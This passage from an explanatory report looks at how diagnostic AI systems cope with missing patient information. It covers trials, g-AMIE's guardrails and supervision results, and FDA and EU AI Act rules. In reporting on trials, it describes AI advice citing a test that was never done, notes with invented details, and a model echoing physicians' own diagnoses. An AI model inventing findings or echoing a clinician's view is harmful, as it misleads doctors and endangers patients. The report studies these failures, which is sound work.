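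*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the planted errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that worsened during the day. Her blood contained antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, an immune disease that weakens the muscles. The advice suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, and supported this with an electromyogram (a recording of the muscles' electrical activity), although the physicians had never received one.

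To catch this error, a physician has to notice that the case contains no such test. That may be harder than spotting a wrong number, especially in a long hospital record where the result could be on another page. The average scores don't show how many physicians noticed the error. Because the researchers wrote the error themselves, the trial doesn't show how often a model would invent a test result unprompted.

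A second opinion can also fail by repeating what the doctor already thinks. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 clinicians work through written cases with an AI model. Bihorac reports that when the model had seen the physician's three diagnoses, its own list included all of them in 48% of the exchanges examined, compared with only 3% when the model went first. If a doctor has missed a disease because nobody asked the right question, a model that starts from the doctor's list may be less likely to raise it. Overall reasoning scores were similar, at 85% when the model went first and 82% when the physician did.

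### Which laboratory failures have appeared in practice?

The table compares failures from the laboratory with the evidence from studies involving people.

| Failure in laboratory tests | Evidence with people |
|---|---|
| Diagnosing from an incomplete account | Seen by Bean and colleagues, though participants were acting |
| Confidence that rises even when the diagnosis is wrong | Seen in real patients by Brodeur and colleagues |
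| Repeated or fruitless questions | Not counted |
| Being misled by false answers | Not tested |
| Recommending tests that the patient can't have | Not tested directly, but reviewers found AMIE's plans less practical |
| Inventing a finding | Doctors' scores fell when researchers planted errors, but the natural rate is unknown |

Fixed-input models have a longer record in hospitals. Kopanitsa, for example, followed four of them in routine care. Conversational systems have no comparable record of what happens over months of use when information is missing.

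False answers would be the easiest gap to study. AMIE's patients gave one history to the system and another to a clinician a few days later, and most had years of records at the same practice. Comparing the three would show how often patients told AMIE something untrue or left out a medicine, and whether this made its diagnoses less accurate. Simulations in which patients invent symptoms suggest that false answers could make diagnoses much less accurate, but no one knows how often real patients mislead a chatbot like this. Some might be more honest with it than with a doctor who they fear will judge them.

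Testing what happens when a scan or blood test is unavailable would require a clinic with fewer resources than the Boston practice.

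## What safeguards do designers and regulators use?

In the Boston study, a physician watched every conversation live, which would cost too much for most clinics. Designers can build cheaper safeguards into the software. Much of the evidence for these safeguards is indirect, because the experiments described so far measured failures more often than remedies.

### Safeguards within the software

A visible list of missing information helps doctors notice what the software has assumed. In the earlier lactate example, a line reading "lactate not measured" would alert the doctor that the software had filled in the value. A full list would be too long to read, since most patients have never had most tests. The software should show only the gaps that could change the diagnosis or treatment.

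Required questions about danger signs guard against premature diagnosis, especially when a complaint sounds mild, which is when Handler and colleagues found models most likely to answer too readily. Before giving any advice about chest pain, a system might have to ask whether the pain began suddenly and whether the patient has fainted. Required questions also make the system check for rare, dangerous diseases that it tends to neglect when it chooses questions by expected information gain. However, they can cause false alarms. If each of ten questions draws a misleading yes from 5% of patients without a dangerous disease, and the errors are independent, about 40% of those patients will give at least one. The list therefore has to be short, and the system should usually ask a further question after a yes before recommending an ambulance.

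Conditional answers, like the lactate cut-off in the same example, help when nobody can obtain a result. Patients need conditions they can check themselves and instructions for what to do if they aren't sure. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that models already give many conditional answers, but they did not test whether patients act on them.

Limits on repeated requests stop a system from continually asking for a fact that nobody has. Based on Ling's results, a sensible limit might let the system reword a request once or twice after an empty reply, after which it would mark the fact as unavailable. Capping the length of the whole conversation is riskier, as GPT-4's low accuracy with a ten-turn limit in AgentClinic showed.

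A system can be designed to give no score when it lacks a minimum set of inputs, which prevents it from calculating a risk mostly from assumptions. However, some of the patients left without a score are already seriously ill, as with Epic's sepsis model. A missing score should therefore prompt someone to order the test or examine the patient. The minimum set depends on the complaint, and includes troponin for chest pain but not for a rash.

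When the system hands over a case, its summary should list what it asked, what the patient answered and what it did not ask. Without the last part, "no back pain" and "nobody asked about back pain" can look the same to the next doctor. The summary also has to be quick to read, because clinicians in the AMIE clinic study did not always manage to read the system's material before the appointment.

### Guardrailed AMIE

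Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, combined several of these measures in a version of AMIE called g-AMIE. It takes the patient's history but may not give individual advice, which they define as a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient, including tests and referrals. The conversation has three phases:

1. g-AMIE takes a broad history until it has enough for a first list of possible diagnoses or reaches a turn limit.
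2. It asks questions that would distinguish between those diagnoses, and updates the list at every turn, until it is confident or reaches another limit.
3. It summarises what it has learned, asks the patient to confirm the summary, and explains that a physician will review the conversation.

A separate component checks each reply for individual advice before the patient sees it, and can revise the reply up to three times. Another then drafts a message to the patient and a medical note in a standard format, with sections for the patient's account, measurements and examination findings, the likely diagnoses, and the plan. A supervising physician reads both drafts alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation. The physician need not be present during the chat, but the patient has to wait for an answer. The note has no section for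 questions that nobody asked, so the physician has to identify them from the transcript.

Vedadi and colleagues tested the design with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. Each actor repeated the same scenario with g-AMIE, an early-career primary care physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (who often work under a physician's supervision in the United States). The clinicians also had to withhold individual advice. More experienced physicians supervised all three groups without knowing who had taken the history, and independent physicians rated the results.

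| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Danger signs covered, out of ten per scenario | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Supervisor accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Raters found too little information for a decision | 6.7% | 8.3% | 18.3% |

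A language model judged whether the diagnoses were correct. Raters thought a tenth of g-AMIE's consultations contained some individual advice, but rated none as definitely containing it. It is hard to tell what counts as advice. In earlier AMIE conversations, three raters agreed about 80% of the time on whether a reply contained any.

g-AMIE covered more danger signs than either human group but still missed over a third of them. Vedadi and colleagues point out that a good clinician would not be expected to ask about all ten. Even so, a thorough interview evidently does not guarantee any particular question, which is a reason to make the most important ones compulsory.

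The supervision was less effective than the high acceptance rate suggests. The supervisors' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only four of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. In 43.3% of scenarios, raters judged that the supervisor had not edited the message appropriately. One likely reason is that g-AMIE's drafts were usually right, so there were more chances to introduce errors than to correct them. The supervisors also had no training in the task, and physicians often disagree about what a good note should contain.

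Supervisors were better at catching invented or misremembered details, which were about as common in g-AMIE's notes as in the clinicians'. In one note, g-AMIE left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and, as a result, rated gallbladder inflammation as less likely. The pain had come up in the conversation, but a supervisor who read only the note could not have known that.

Supervising physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing a g-AMIE case than physicians in an earlier study spent on a full text consultation. Supervisors still found the work demanding, partly because g-AMIE's notes were long. In interviews, they said they wanted more ways to contact patients directly and arrange more urgent care. If they noticed that information was missing because g-AMIE had not asked for it, they could not simply ask the patient.

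The comparison with clinicians probably favors g-AMIE. Physicians are not used to withholding advice, and none of the clinicians had been trained to do so or to consult by text in this way. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also funded the study. The comparison was between the three groups, so it does not show how well g-AMIE would perform if patients deliberately withheld or falsified information.

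Delayed review also works poorly in emergencies. Vedadi and colleagues describe a faster alternative at Alan, a telehealth company, where a general practitioner must rate every chatbot reply within 15 minutes and can take over the conversation. This takes up a doctor's time, and Alan excludes high-risk conversations. ASHABot, which answers questions from community health workers in India, needs less supervision. It sends any question it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply.

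### The US exemption for decision support

American law exempts some decision support software from the rules for medical devices. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration last revised on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The software must meet all four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as an ECG trace.
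2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Under these criteria, software that gives a doctor a list of possible diagnoses based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values can avoid device regulation. Software that uses ECG reports and blood tests to identify a possible heart attack can't, partly because the decision is time-critical and the doctor may not have time to check the reasoning. The boundary is uncertain because the FDA has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software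 Guidance* (2026). Software that advises patients directly also counts as a device, although under other policies the FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules for some products.

Under the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the required inputs, explain how to obtain them and set requirements for their quality. The output should also alert the professional to "missing, corrupted, or unexpected input data values". In one FDA example, software that suggests treatments for kidney failure indicates whether any expected information was missing from the patient's record. In another, software that tracks a lung patient's daily steps reports how many days have no data.

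A company can depart from these recommendations if it still satisfies the law. They cover only disclosure, so a program could correctly report that troponin is missing and still rank the possible diagnoses badly without it. The exemption doesn't cover urgent tools such as sepsis alarms, for which a missing result can be especially dangerous, and the guidance doesn't explain what the device rules require of them.

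### European duties that have not started yet

The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment before sale. Manufacturers wanted the Act's requirements for medical technology to be handled through the existing device rules, but MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that this did not happen, so they will have to comply with both sets of law.

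In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties until 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices and 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that made the change, cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight. As of December 2026, none of the duties in this table applies to a diagnostic system sold as a medical device. The duties listed come from the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

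| Subject | Developer's duty | Hospital's or clinic's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | Specify the inputs in the instructions, when appropriate | Ensure that inputs under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative |
| Accuracy | Reach an appropriate level, declare it, and describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect it | Monitor the system and suspend it if it may present a risk |
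| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it | Assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority |

The Act requires developers to make their training and test data as complete as possible, but it sets no such standard for the facts about an individual patient. A hospital might meet its duty to use representative data and still run the system on a patient with no lactate result, because "representative" describes a whole collection of data. The developer's duty to describe circumstances that affect accuracy is more useful. If a developer knows or could foresee that a model becomes much less accurate without lactate, it should warn the hospital in the instructions.

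The Act also requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and suggests backup or fail-safe plans. Referring a patient when an essential input is missing would be one such plan, though the Act does not mention it. The oversight rules require developers to help users stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output. Awareness may not be enough to prevent this bias, since planted errors lowered the scores of Pakistani physicians who had taken a course on evaluating AI advice.

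The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires, in general terms, that software perform reliably for its intended use. The balance between this regulation and the AI Act could still change before 2028. The Commission can limit particular AI Act duties where device law gives equal or better protection. In December 2025 it also proposed making the device rules the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026).

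### Does anyone have to test a system with information withheld?

The FDA's guidance and the AI Act do not specifically require developers to test systems on incomplete records. The Act requires developers to test high-risk systems before sale, against measures and thresholds set in advance, but these need only suit the system's purpose. A developer might therefore measure accuracy on complete records alone.

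In the *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist* for research papers about prediction models, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) ask researchers to report how many values are missing for each input, how they handled the gaps, and why they left out any patients or inputs. Researchers presenting a new model should also explain what to do when an input is unavailable or of poor quality in daily practice, and whether users need training to handle it. If the model will fill in missing values during use, the researchers should evaluate that method too.

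That last recommendation covers part of a withheld-information test, because it concerns how the model handles gaps in its inputs. But TRIPOD+AI is a reporting guideline with no legal force, and this recommendation does not apply to papers that only evaluate an existing model. The guideline was also written for models that predict from a set of inputs, so it does not cover whether a conversational system requests the missing fact, invents it or refers the patient to a doctor.

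Developers could run such a test with existing methods. A company could show its product the same patients with varying amounts of evidence, as Yang and Wu did, and set a limit in advance on how often the product may give a confident diagnosis when a decisive result has been removed.
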